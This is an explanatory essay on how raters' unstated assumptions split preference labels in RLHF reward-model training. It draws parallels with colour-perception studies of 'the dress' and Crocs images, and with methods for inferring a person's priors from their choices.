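# Stable hidden priors behind rater disagreement in preference data

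## How unstated assumptions divide raters

Developers of AI assistants train them partly on people's judgements. They show a person, called a rater, a prompt and two responses, and ask which response is better. They record the answer as a preference label. They then use thousands of these labels to fit a reward model, a program that gives any response a numerical score, and adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

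Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. Carelessness and taste explain some of this disagreement, but unstated assumptions also contribute. A short prompt leaves out most of its context, and each rater assumes the rest. One rater might assume that a schoolchild asked the question, and another that a doctoral student did. They may then choose opposite responses even though they agree completely about what each student would need. An assumption that a rater holds before seeing the item and never states is a hidden prior.

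### From labels to scores

OpenAI set the pattern for collecting preference data with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Most of the prompts came from customers, and the contractors could not see the context in which a customer had sent one. OpenAI told them to infer the writer's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the company had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it never saw most of their disagreements.

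Many projects now ask raters to grade how much better one response is than another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version November 2026) describes five- and eight-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but says developers still tend to reduce the grade to a two-way choice before training. AI systems also supply many labels. Lambert reports that academic studies find these about as good as human labels, but that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

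The usual route from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing. To fit a reward model, developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label carries a penalty of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), which is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the reward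 model is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

This formula treats all disagreement as noise. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting score gap r_A − r_B is about 1, and the other 27 labels count as chance departures from a ranking that everyone shares. Lambert calls the choices "a noisy reflection" of the underlying scores. Liu and colleagues state the premise explicitly: all raters have the same preference mechanism. A common refinement gives each rater a reliability β that multiplies the gap, so the probability of choosing A becomes σ(β(r_A − r_B)). A β near zero makes a rater's choices almost random. But no positive β makes a rater more likely than not to choose the lower-scored response, and a negative β would make the rater favour the lower-scored response on every pair.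 The model therefore treats a rater who has a consistent reason for choosing the lower-scored response on some pairs as careless.

### The p-value example

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability a person gives to a possibility before looking at the evidence. To update it, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. When the evidence is weak, the conclusion stays close to the prior. Vision works in a similar way, and a photograph of a dress once split viewers into two camps because they assumed different lighting.

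In a hypothetical example, raters compare two responses to the prompt "What is a p-value?", which doesn't specify who is asking. Response A is plain and response B is technical. Every rater agrees that A is worth 2 to a beginner and 0 to a statistics student, and that B is worth 0 to a beginner and 2 to a statistics student. Raters in group 1 assume an 80% chance that the asker is a beginner, and raters in group 2 assume a 30% chance.

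A sensible rater judges each response by its expected value, which is its average value across the kinds of asker, weighted by how probable each kind is. For group 1, the expected value of A is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Suppose also that each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in expected value in place of the gap in scores.

| | Assumed chance of a beginner | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Gap (A − B) | Chance of choosing A |
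|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | +1.2 | 0.77 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

Same text, same values, opposite choices. For a rater who puts the chance of a beginner at p, the gap is 4p − 2, so the preference flips at 50%. (Expected value is an idealisation. Lambert notes that a classic theorem of decision theory licenses it, under assumptions that real raters often violate.)

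A more informative prompt would reduce the disagreement. Suppose the asker had added a remark that is five times as likely to come from a statistics student as from a beginner. Group 1's probability that the asker is a beginner would fall from 80% to 44%, and group 2's from 30% to 8%. Both groups would then lean towards B, group 1 only slightly. Hidden priors should therefore divide raters mostly on short prompts with little context.

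Such prompts are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had a language model classify 3,580 queries from five AI benchmark datasets. It marked 76% as open-ended and 18% as lacking essential information. As with the p-value question, a good answer to one of their examples, "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", depends on how much the asker already knows. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which manually examined response pairs that raters disagreed on in two preference datasets, also found that raters disagreed over responses that suited users with different backgrounds and goals.

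If missing context causes disagreement, supplying it should reduce that disagreement. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by inventing a plausible context for each query, written as follow-up questions with answers, and showing it to some judges but not others. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three pairs of AI models. On the same responses, agreement was higher with context than without it for all three pairs, rising from 70.7% to 75.0%, from 66.0% to 71.3% and from 71.3% to 74.0%. (A two-to-one vote already scores 67% on this measure, so the starting point was low.) None of these gains was statistically significant, but the gains for AI judges, between 8 and 11 points, were. The human results are therefore only weak evidence that context reduces disagreement. Part of the gain may also have come from the procedure, because judges who were shown the context had to check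 each response against it item by item first, which gave them a shared checklist as well as a shared picture of the asker.

### What pooling and cleaning do to the split

With groups of equal size, the share of labels for A is the average of 0.77 and 0.31, or 0.54. A reward model that fits this share exactly gives A a lead of 0.16, which would describe a rater who finds the two responses nearly equal, but no rater in either group does. The share also depends on how many raters are hired from each group. With seven raters from group 1 for every three from group 2, the share for A would be 0.63 and the lead 0.54, although nobody's opinion had changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on who was sampled and how the fit combines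 their comparisons.

Three quarters of the 46% of labels that favour B come from group 2 raters who chose the response that their own assumption favours. Only the remaining quarter come from group 1 raters who went against their own assessment. Someone who took A as the correct answer would count all of these labels as errors. Estimates of noise in real data may include the same kind of disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in some public preference datasets at close to 50%. The paper notes that ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, but it counts that disagreement as noise too.

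Data cleaning goes further than the formula by removing some of the disagreement before training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as training on the majority label and dropping or giving less weight to the items with most disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the details for a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters graded each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three grades that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those lay more than 2 points apart, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something.

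If the p-value pair is shown with A first, and three raters from group 1 grade it −2 while two from group 2 grade it +2, the filter keeps only the three grades of −2 and the dataset records a unanimous win for A. If one of the group 1 raters is replaced by someone from group 2, the dataset records a unanimous win for B. If only three raters see the pair and they split two to one, their grades are 4 points apart and the filter drops the pair. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in the finished data (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and credit the filtering for part of it. The filter surely removes plenty of real mistakes, and reward models trained on the data scored about 10 points above earlier ones on two standard tests. But those tests allow only one right answer per pair, so they don't measure whether the filter has removed a legitimate second answer.

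### Four sources of a split

Raters may split 54 to 46 because they hold different priors, have different values, read the instruction differently, or waver between the answers. These causes call for very different remedies, but the vote totals for a single pair look the same in each case.

A difference in values can produce the same rating as a difference in beliefs about who is asking. Suppose a rater shares group 1's belief that 80% of askers are beginners, but thinks plain explanations of p-values mislead people, and so rates A half a point below B even for a beginner. Like everyone else, this rater thinks A is 2 points worse than B for a student. The expected gap is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.8, the same as for a group 2 rater. If both raters learn that the asker is a beginner, the group 2 rater's gap rises to +2 and they switch to A, while the other rater's gap rises only to −0.5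 and they still prefer B.

Where priors differ, supplying the missing fact resolves the dispute, and a developer can state it in the prompt or have the assistant ask for it. Developers can also check a prior about who asks against usage records. If the records showed that 60% of people who send this prompt are beginners, the gap would be +0.4, and A would be the better single answer by both groups' standards. Usage records can't settle a difference in values, such as whether a beginner is better off with an easy explanation or an exact one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalisation may be the right response to such differences.

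They instead recommend writing a better instruction when raters interpret the existing one differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so they are in effect answering different questions. In the p-value case, one rater might take "helpful" to mean easy to follow and another to mean complete, even if both picture the same asker and care about the same things. Asking the same people again will not expose the problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

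Raters sometimes disagree by chance, because of slips, fatigue, near-ties or answers with no opinion behind them. More labels per item will average out the harmless part of this noise, but the rest can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Other sources classify disagreement differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates label noise from preference ambiguity, where several responses are valid under different user intentions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of rater disagreement in language tasks, sorts the causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the rater, and labels each as systematic or random. Hidden priors fit more than one of the survey's categories because they need both an ambiguous text and raters who differ.

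Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer the most exact scheme, in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They object that machine learning commonly treats all disagreement as noise, and they trace a label to the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, the rater's stable interpretation of that item, and momentary noise. They list "strong priors" among the stable tendencies, meaning a habit of favouring one label over another. The prior in the p-value example is different, because it favours the plain response on that pair but may have no effect on a pair of poems. It fits better under the rater's stable interpretation of the item.

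### Hidden context and the order of work

All four sources are cases of hidden context, a term from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) for any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The paper represents the value of a response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and the data show only an average over z. In the p-value example z is the rater's group, but it could also be the day of the week, a momentary lapse, or which of two instructions the rater was following.

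Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms the students who need it. The researchers also prove that the usual way of fitting preference data ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. The term "hidden context" is useful because it is broad, but its breadth also means that finding hidden context does not yet point to a remedy.

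A remedy takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The people collecting labels have to attach a rater identifier to each one, because anonymous labels for the p-value pair show only a 54% preference for A. Some raters then label some items a second time, to test whether the disagreement is stable or comes from wavering. If it is stable, the analyst looks for groups of raters who answer alike across many items, then for the assumption that divides the groups, which may be a value or a reading of the instruction. It makes sense to build the division into the reward model only after these steps. Finally, the developer has to decide which response to train for when the assistant cannot tell who is asking.

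## Images that divide viewers into groups

Researchers know more about hidden priors in colour vision than in preference data. In a colour experiment, they can choose the object and the light, so they know what a viewer must assume to see one colour rather than another. They have studied one photograph especially closely.

### The dress

In February 2015 a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet because people could not agree on its colours. Some saw white with gold lace and others saw blue with black lace, even on the same screen. The dress was blue and black. Cecilia Bleasdale had photographed it on her phone in an English shop, late on a winter afternoon.

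Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, surveyed 13,417 people online in two runs a year apart. In the first run, 59% saw white and gold and 27% saw blue and black. In the second, 56% saw white and gold and 31% saw blue and black. Blue and black is the more common answer in other samples. In *Individual Differences in Colour Perception*, Jeong and Jeong (2021) found that 71% of 90 Korean viewers saw blue and black.

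The wording of the question also affects how divided viewers appear. In *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* (2018), Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues asked 52 young adults to name the colours in their own words. 31% gave neither standard answer, and most of these said some version of blue and gold. When the same people adjusted a patch of light to match the dress, their matches formed a continuum from blue to yellow, although those for the brighter stripes came close to forming two separate clusters. A choice between two answers therefore makes the groups look further apart than they are, and preference labels usually force the same kind of choice.

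Wallisch and Karlovich (2019), in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, estimate that about 1% of people switch back and forth between the two views of the dress, whereas ambiguous drawings such as the Necker cube flip for most people. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, attribute this to the photograph's realism. Viewers believe they are looking at a real dress, which can have only one set of colours, so they trust their first interpretation. Answers seem less stable over longer periods. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, cite data in which 45% of people new to the image changed their answer between the first viewing and later ones. In Wallisch's first survey, only a minority reported a change, mostly from white and gold to the dress's true colours.

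### How assumed lighting changes the colour

The light a surface sends to the eye depends on both the surface and the light falling on it. White paper in bluish shade can send the eye the same mixture of wavelengths as blue paper in white light. The visual system estimates the lighting and corrects for it, so a shirt looks about the same colour indoors and outdoors. This ability, called colour constancy, works automatically, and people are mostly unaware of the estimate behind it.

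Two viewers can see the dress as different colors if they estimate the light falling on it differently, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the body of the dress sends the eye 40 units of yellow light and 60 of blue. If the light falling on it contained 50 units of yellow and 75 of blue, the fabric reflected 80% of each and must be white. If the light contained 160 units of yellow and 80 of blue, the fabric reflected 25% of the yellow and 75% of the blue and must be blue. The lace, which is a dull yellow in the image, looks gold to a viewer who discounts blue light and black to one who discounts yellow light.

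*Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants* (Aston, Denisova and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who see the dress as white and gold tend to perceive the lighting in the photograph as bluer and darker, while those who see it as blue and black tend to perceive the lighting as yellower and brighter.

Most photographs contain enough clues to show how the scene was lit. Witzel and colleagues explain that in this one, the colours of the dress run from blue to yellow, as daylight does, and the yellowish background lies on the same blue-yellow line. A viewer can therefore attribute the contrast between dress and background to the fabric or to a difference in lighting. When researchers in an earlier experiment they describe shifted the photograph's colours away from the daylight range, everyone reported similar colours.

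Ambiguous lighting explains why people could disagree, but not why a given person sees white. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) suggested that viewers have different priors about light. Some expect cool light, as from a blue sky, and others expect warm light, as from an incandescent bulb. As in the p-value example, the prior determines the outcome because the evidence is too weak to.

### Tests of the lighting account

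Wallisch asked people what they had assumed about the lighting. Those who believed that the dress was in shadow, where light is bluish, were more likely to see white and gold, with a difference of about 20% in the first run and 40% in the second. In the second run, people who assumed natural light were also more likely to see white and gold than those who assumed artificial light. But respondents were recalling their first impression, and their belief about the lighting may have come from the colour they saw. Someone who sees a white dress with a blue tinge has good reason to conclude that it is in shadow.

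Witzel and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the assumption first. In one experiment, 31 people adjusted a disk on a screen to match the dress and then the light they thought was falling on it. The bluer the light they assumed, the less blue the dress looked to them. In a second experiment, the researchers suggested one kind of lighting before people saw the ambiguous photograph, and this influenced the colours they saw. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues had also switched the colour people saw in the dress by adding clear lighting cues. These manipulations are the best evidence that the assumption about lighting causes the colour people see.

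Hesslinger and Carbon removed lighting cues from the photograph. They tested 48 people on a calibrated screen and used their ratings of how blue the original looked to divide them into 24 white-and-gold viewers and 24 blue-and-black viewers. Everyone also rated a cropped version and 34 scrambled versions, which a program made by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. The squares ranged from 200 pixels wide to a single pixel. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two groups' ratings of the original differed by 43 points. The gap narrowed as the squares shrank and was no longer statistically significant at 5 pixels or less.

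Scrambling moves the pixels without changing their colours, so the colours alone can't produce the split. However, the researchers point out that scrambling also destroys the shape and texture of the dress, which may be clues to its colour. The gap between the groups would also be expected to narrow somewhat on any other image, because the groups were defined by their ratings of the original.

People may not be able to report the assumption they are using. Martinovic (2019), in *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street*, asked 140 people to rate how warm the light in the photograph was, and their ratings were unrelated to the colours they saw. Their answers about the light's direction were related to those colours: white-and-gold viewers were more likely to place the light behind the dress than to one side. Adjustment tasks may reveal more than ratings. Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner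 (2017), in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, inserted a virtual ball into the scene and asked viewers to adjust the light on it until it looked like a white ball that belonged there. In the foreground, people who saw a white dress chose bluer light.

### Where the assumption comes from

These studies largely agree that the lighting people assume affects the colour they see, but differ on whether that assumption is a lasting trait of the viewer.

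Wallisch argues that viewers' assumptions about the lighting on the dress come from experience. People who get up early see more daylight, and people who stay up late see more artificial light, which until recently was mostly yellowish. Consistent with this, self-described early risers were more likely to see the dress as white and gold in both surveys, and the effect grew with the strength of the habit. Late risers were also more likely to assume that the dress was under artificial light.

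Laboratory studies have found little support for this. Aston's 2017 thesis, *Using an illumination discrimination paradigm to investigate the role of illumination priors*, found only a weak and statistically non-significant link between sleep habits and colour matches among 32 people. Feitosa-Santana and colleagues found no link among the 46 people who completed their questionnaire. Samples this small can easily miss a modest effect, so these results don't refute Wallisch, but they suggest that bedtime is a poor guide to any one person's lighting prior.

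Witzel and colleagues doubt that lasting priors are needed. They think each viewer makes an assumption on the spot to make sense of this particular photograph. Aston objects that the two groups should then not differ in any other predictable way, and takes the weak link with sleep habits as a reason to keep open the possibility of lasting priors. Hesslinger and Carbon found another hint of a lasting difference when they showed people plain fields of colour between white and blue. Blue-and-black viewers reported slightly more blue.

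This dispute matters for preference data because a developer can learn raters' assumptions from some of their labels and predict others if raters carry those assumptions from item to item. If they made a new assumption for every prompt, there would be no stable groups to find, even if their disagreements were sensible.

### Physiological explanations

Some researchers look for the cause in the eye itself. *Blue-Black or White-Gold?* (2016) found that people with more macular pigment, a yellow pigment in the retina that absorbs blue light, were more likely to see white and gold. Wallisch finds the result interesting but the effect too small to explain the full range of responses. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* (Morimoto, Fukuda and Uchikawa, 2021) lists other studies that found associations between the colours people see and both pupil size and how strongly people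 respond to blue and yellow.

Feitosa-Santana and colleagues asked people to adjust a patch of light until it looked pure white, and those who saw the dress as white and gold added more blue. This could reflect differences in the visual system or in the light each person has lived in. They conclude that none of the proposed explanations is complete. Genes seem to account for only about a third of the variation, according to a twin study that Wallisch cites.

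Physiology and assumed lighting could both contribute, since a difference in the eye might bias a person's estimate of the light. But a fixed property of the eye alone can't explain why a lighting cue changes the colour the same person sees.

### Crocs and socks

An explanation of one photograph may not apply to others. After the dress, other images also divided viewers, including a sneaker that most people see as grey with turquoise laces and others see as pink with white laces. All of these images arose by accident. Wallisch and Karlovich reasoned that if they understood what caused the disagreement, they should be able to make such an image on purpose.

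The researchers began with an object whose colour a viewer could not guess. They chose Crocs, plastic clogs that came in 28 colours, and photographed a pink pair and a mint pair on a plain black background, which gave no clue to the lighting. They lit the pink Crocs with green light and the mint Crocs with pinkish-orange light, adjusting it until the Crocs reflected roughly grey light. They could not always adjust their lamp finely enough, so they finished some images with slight digital filtering.

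Viewers disagreed about the color of the Crocs depending on how they interpreted the white tube socks, which looked greenish under green light. Viewers who expect such socks to be white can infer that the light is green, discount it and see pink Crocs. Those who accept that the socks might be green have no reason to discount the light, so they see grey or green Crocs. Under the principle Wallisch and Karlovich call SURFPAD, substantial uncertainty combined with "ramified or forked" priors and assumptions yields disagreement.

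They recruited volunteers through Twitter and Facebook in the summer of 2019 and kept 5,762 after excluding people who had a colour-vision deficiency or said they were not taking the survey seriously. Each volunteer saw seven Crocs images, plus the dress and the sneaker, one per page, and could not go back.

Under ordinary light, about 98% of viewers named the manufacturer's colour. Under coloured light, they agreed far less. In the image that divided viewers most evenly, pink Crocs under green light looked green to 40% of viewers, and pink, grey and beige to more than 10% each. Viewers who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely as other viewers to see these Crocs as pink. The other viewers were more than twice as likely to see them as grey and more than four times as likely to see them as green.

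Disagreement thus required uncertainty as well as different priors. The raters in the p-value example would also nearly agree if the prompt contained a strong enough clue. If it included a remark 50 times as likely to come from a statistics student as from a beginner, the two groups' chances of choosing the plain response would fall from 77% and 31% to 15% and 12%, with their priors unchanged. Aston and colleagues report a similar contrast with the real dress, which 46% of 847 people called blue and black under a mixture of bluish and yellowish light, compared with 86% under plain white light. To detect hidden priors, a developer therefore needs some items that leave the situation ambiguous.

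Viewers were also consistent from one image to the next. In another photograph of the pink Crocs, 18% of the whole sample saw pink, compared with 86% of those who had seen pink in the image that divided viewers most. The researchers compared the four possible answers to the most divisive image with answers to each of the four other coloured-light images. In all 16 comparisons, viewers who saw a colour in one image were more likely to see it in the other, by 21 percentage points on average, a pattern that random guessing would not produce.

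The evidence about where the sock assumption comes from is weaker. Participants answered the question about the socks straight after seeing the most divided image, which may have drawn their attention to the socks in later images and so raised consistency. Their answers may also just restate what they saw, since a viewer who has inferred green light, for whatever reason, will see both white socks and pink Crocs. The twelvefold difference therefore shows that people's interpretations are consistent with each other, but not that a belief about the socks came first. A more independent measure was whether people wore tube socks themselves. Those who did were more likely to see white socks and pink Crocs, but Wallisch and Karlovich admit that the effects were too small for them to claim a good understanding of the cause. They also suggest a control that they did not run, pairing the same Crocs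 with socks that do not reflect the coloured light.

The participants were volunteers, about two thirds of them women, who reported what they saw on their own screens. Poor screens can't explain much of the split, given the 98% agreement under ordinary light. The results are a weaker guide to how common each percept would be in the general population. The survey also did not retest anyone on a later day.

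### How far a prior reaches

The color people saw in the most divisive Crocs image also predicted the color they saw in the sneaker. Almost 90% of those who saw pink Crocs saw a pink sneaker, compared with just over 10% of those who saw green Crocs. People who believe socks are white probably also believe shoelaces are white. But how people saw the dress had almost no relation to how they saw these Crocs or the socks.

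All three images are ambiguous largely because different kinds of light could have produced their colours. Morimoto and colleagues used a computer model to find which kinds of light could have produced the sneaker's colours. Yellowish and bluish light fitted almost equally well, depending on the brightness assumed in the model, and the same was true of the dress. According to Wallisch and Karlovich, the prior that resolves the ambiguity is an expectation about fabric for the Crocs and the sneaker, and an expectation about daylight for the dress. The colours involved also differ, with the Crocs images ambiguous between pink and green and the dress between blue and yellow.

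If raters' priors are equally specific, two raters who make the same assumption about who asks statistics questions may make different assumptions about who asks medical questions or requests poems. A developer should then look for groups of raters within a topic, and check whether the same groups appear on other topics before applying them to all of a rater's labels.

Demographic data would not have revealed these groups. Gender had little or no effect on how people saw the dress or the Crocs. Age had a clearer effect on some images. The share of people who saw the dress as white and gold fell from about 60% in middle age to about 30% at 75. But age correlates with changes in the eye, daily routine and lifetime exposure to light, and Wallisch could not tell which was responsible. A rater pool balanced by age and gender could still have a badly unbalanced mix of assumptions. Some priors about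 who is asking may correlate more closely with a rater's occupation, but a developer would have to test that.

Wallisch and Karlovich suspect that differing priors also drive political polarisation, though their data cover only colour. People who see the dress as white and gold usually continue to do so after learning that it is blue and black, whereas a rater who learns that a beginner asked the question can choose the other response. A rater's assumption is therefore easier to test than a viewer's assumption about light, because researchers can change the context of the question.

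## Recovering a person's prior from their choices

In the Crocs-and-socks survey, researchers asked viewers directly about the socks, and the answers may only have restated what the viewers saw. Psychologists can also estimate a person's prior without asking about it, by collecting the person's choices on many items and working out which prior would best explain them.

### Working backwards from answers

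Researchers begin with a model of how a person with a given prior would answer. Vision scientists call this an ideal observer model. It takes an item, a prior and an amount of noise, and gives the probability of each possible answer. The p-value example already contains a model of this kind, in which a rater who puts the chance of a beginner at p chooses the plain response with probability σ(4p − 2). Researchers then collect real answers and use Bayes' rule to find the priors that would have made those answers likely:

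P(π | R, S) ∝ P(π) × ∫ P(R | S, π, Ω) P(Ω) dΩ

Here π is the person's prior, S the items they saw and R their answers. Ω represents the noise and bias in their responses, which the researcher doesn't know and so averages over. The probability that someone holds a certain prior, given their answers, is proportional to how plausible that prior was before the researcher saw the answers, times the probability that a person with that prior would have given them. The person uses Bayes' rule to judge each item, and the researcher uses it again to infer the person's prior.

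Suppose a new rater is equally likely to belong to group 1, which puts the chance of a beginner at 80%, or group 2, which puts it at 30%. The rater labels five pairs built like the p-value pair and chooses the plain response on four. Each plain choice multiplies the odds on group 1 by 0.77/0.31, or about 2.5, and each technical choice multiplies them by 0.23/0.69, or about a third. After all five choices, the odds on group 1 are 13 to 1. With eight plain choices out of ten, they would be 160 to 1.

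Estimating one rater's value of p from scratch takes far more labels than placing the rater in a known group. For a rater whose true value is 80%, ten labels give an estimate with a standard error of about 19 percentage points, and 100 labels reduce it to about 6.

### Cognitive tomography

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) applied this method to faces in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*. They described each face by two numbers, its positions along the two main directions in which shape varied across a large sample of scanned faces. Each possible face is then a point on a plane, and a person's prior assigns a probability to each point. The name "cognitive tomography" comes from medical tomography, which reconstructs a body's structure from many simple measurements; here, each measurement was a single choice.

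Ten people did two tasks with these faces. In the familiarity task, they saw two faces and chose the more familiar one. The model assumes that people choose, with some noise, the face to which their map gives the higher probability.

In the odd-one-out task, participants saw three faces and chose the one that looked most different. In 90% of trials the three faces were equally far apart on the map, so distance alone could not determine the answer. In the model, people weigh three hypotheses, one for each face that could be the odd one out. Under each hypothesis, the other two images are noisy views of the same face. Someone who considers a certain kind of face common is more likely to judge that two similar faces of that kind belong to different people. They therefore tend to pick the odd one out from the densest region of their map.

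The maps often had several peaks and differed greatly from person to person. But one person's maps from the two tasks were more alike than different people's maps from the same task. The difference was clear when the comparison used the familiarity maps (p = 0.00005) and only just significant with the odd-one-out maps (p = 0.047). A prior estimated from one task might only reflect a quirk in how someone does that task, but such a quirk is unlikely to produce similar maps through two different decision rules.

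Houlsby and colleagues also repeated some trials. People gave the same answer 76% of the time on the familiarity task, where random answers would match 50% of the time, and 62% of the time on the odd-one-out task, where random answers would match 33% of the time. The more consistent a person was, the better their two maps matched, with a correlation of 0.69. The researchers infer that noisy answers caused the mismatches, not different priors in the two tasks. That is plausible, but with only ten people the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.9.

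The maps also predicted answers to new combinations of faces well above chance, both within each task and from one task to the other. On the familiarity task, the predictions were nearly as accurate as people's own inconsistency allowed. Maps from the familiarity task predicted odd-one-out answers as well as maps from the odd-one-out task did.

To test whether the detail in the maps mattered, the researchers replaced each map with a single smooth hill that had the same centre and spread. Predictions got worse on both tasks. The researchers also compared cognitive tomography with a standard machine-learning classifier, which learned directly which faces led to which answers, without modelling a prior. Cognitive tomography predicted answers better on the familiarity task (p = 0.023), but its lead on the odd-one-out task could have been chance (p = 0.076).

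Within a single task, predictions improved only modestly when the model included a prior. The bigger advantage was that the prior could also be used to predict answers to a different question, which the classifier could not do. The same may be true of preference data. A flexible model of each rater could predict that rater's labels quite well without representing the rater's assumption about who is asking. An estimate of that assumption should also predict what the rater will do when the question changes.

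### Beliefs beyond perception

A prior about who sends a prompt is more like an ordinary belief than a map of faces. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities* (2025) applies the inverse method to judgements of probability, and infers from people's behaviour both their prior and how they internally encode a probability.

*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (Granwald, Dayan and colleagues, 2025) estimated people's prior belief that their own actions will succeed. In one task, 279 participants imagined meeting a robber on the way home with their tips. They could hand over the money or fight, which had a cost and might fail. In the other, they ran a factory and could let a machine break or pay for a repair that might not work. The chance that fighting or repairing would succeed was hidden and specific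 to each robber or machine, which participants faced four to eight times in a row. Their first choices with each new robber or machine depended mostly on their prior belief, and their later choices showed how they updated it.

A model with one prior for both tasks fitted the group better than a model with a separate prior for each. But the researchers estimated that the single prior described only 58% of participants better in the first round and 69% in the second. A sizeable minority seem to have expected different things from robbers and machines, even though the two choices had nearly the same structure. Like the dress and the Crocs, this suggests that priors can be quite specific.

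### Retests

A developer who wants to use a rater's prior next month needs it to be stable. Granwald and colleagues retested 101 of their participants after about 16 days, with new robbers and machines. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.75 for the average chance of success that people expected and 0.65 for the spread of their prior.

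Perceptual tasks give similar figures. In *Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli*, Pálffy, Farkas and colleagues (2021) tested 29 people twice, a week apart. Participants watched a pair of dots turn from vertical to horizontal and reported the direction. In 30% of trials, nothing on the screen showed which way the dots had turned. A tone and a moving disk beforehand hinted at the direction, but the meaning of the hint changed from time to time. People differed in how much they followed the hints and how much they repeated their previous answer, and these differences mostly persisted in the second session.

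Goodwin, Hester and Garrido (2023) found a median intraclass correlation of 0.83 for the average of two sessions, equivalent to about 0.71 for one session, in *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making*. Some results also depended on a few extreme participants. When Pálffy and colleagues left out two of them, the reliability of people's tendency to trust the tone over the disk fell to 0.39 and was no longer statistically significant.

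Goodwin and colleagues had 37 people guess where a hidden coin had landed in a pond. Five splashes gave noisy evidence of its position, and experience with the thrower gave a prior. The weight people put on the splashes relative to the prior had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 over two weeks.

Both perceptual studies measured how heavily people relied on expectations they learned during the experiment. Only Granwald and colleagues retested the content of a belief people brought with them. A hidden prior about who is asking is a belief of that kind, so the most relevant retest evidence comes from one study and covers about two weeks.

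It is also doubtful that some people generally rely on priors more than others. In *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* (2020), Haarsma, Knolle and colleagues played blends of the sounds "ba" and "da" to 91 people, some healthy, some at risk of psychosis and some who had recently had a first episode. They measured how far lip movements (a perceptual prior) and written letters (a cognitive prior) changed what people heard. Across the whole sample, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. The correlation was 0.52 among the 32 healthy people and −0.33 in the at-risk group, and only the result for healthy people remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Goodwin and colleagues describe an experiment with four visual illusions that found no common factor behind people's reliance on priors. A developer shouldn't expect to find one number for each rater that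 measures how strongly they rely on priors.

### Other explanations for the same answers

An estimated prior is only as accurate as the model used to infer it, because noise, the consequences of mistakes and response habits can all affect choices in ways that look like the effect of a prior.

The coin task shows how noise does this. A sensible guess is a weighted average of the centre of the splashes and the centre of the prior, and the weight on the splashes is

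w = σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_L²)

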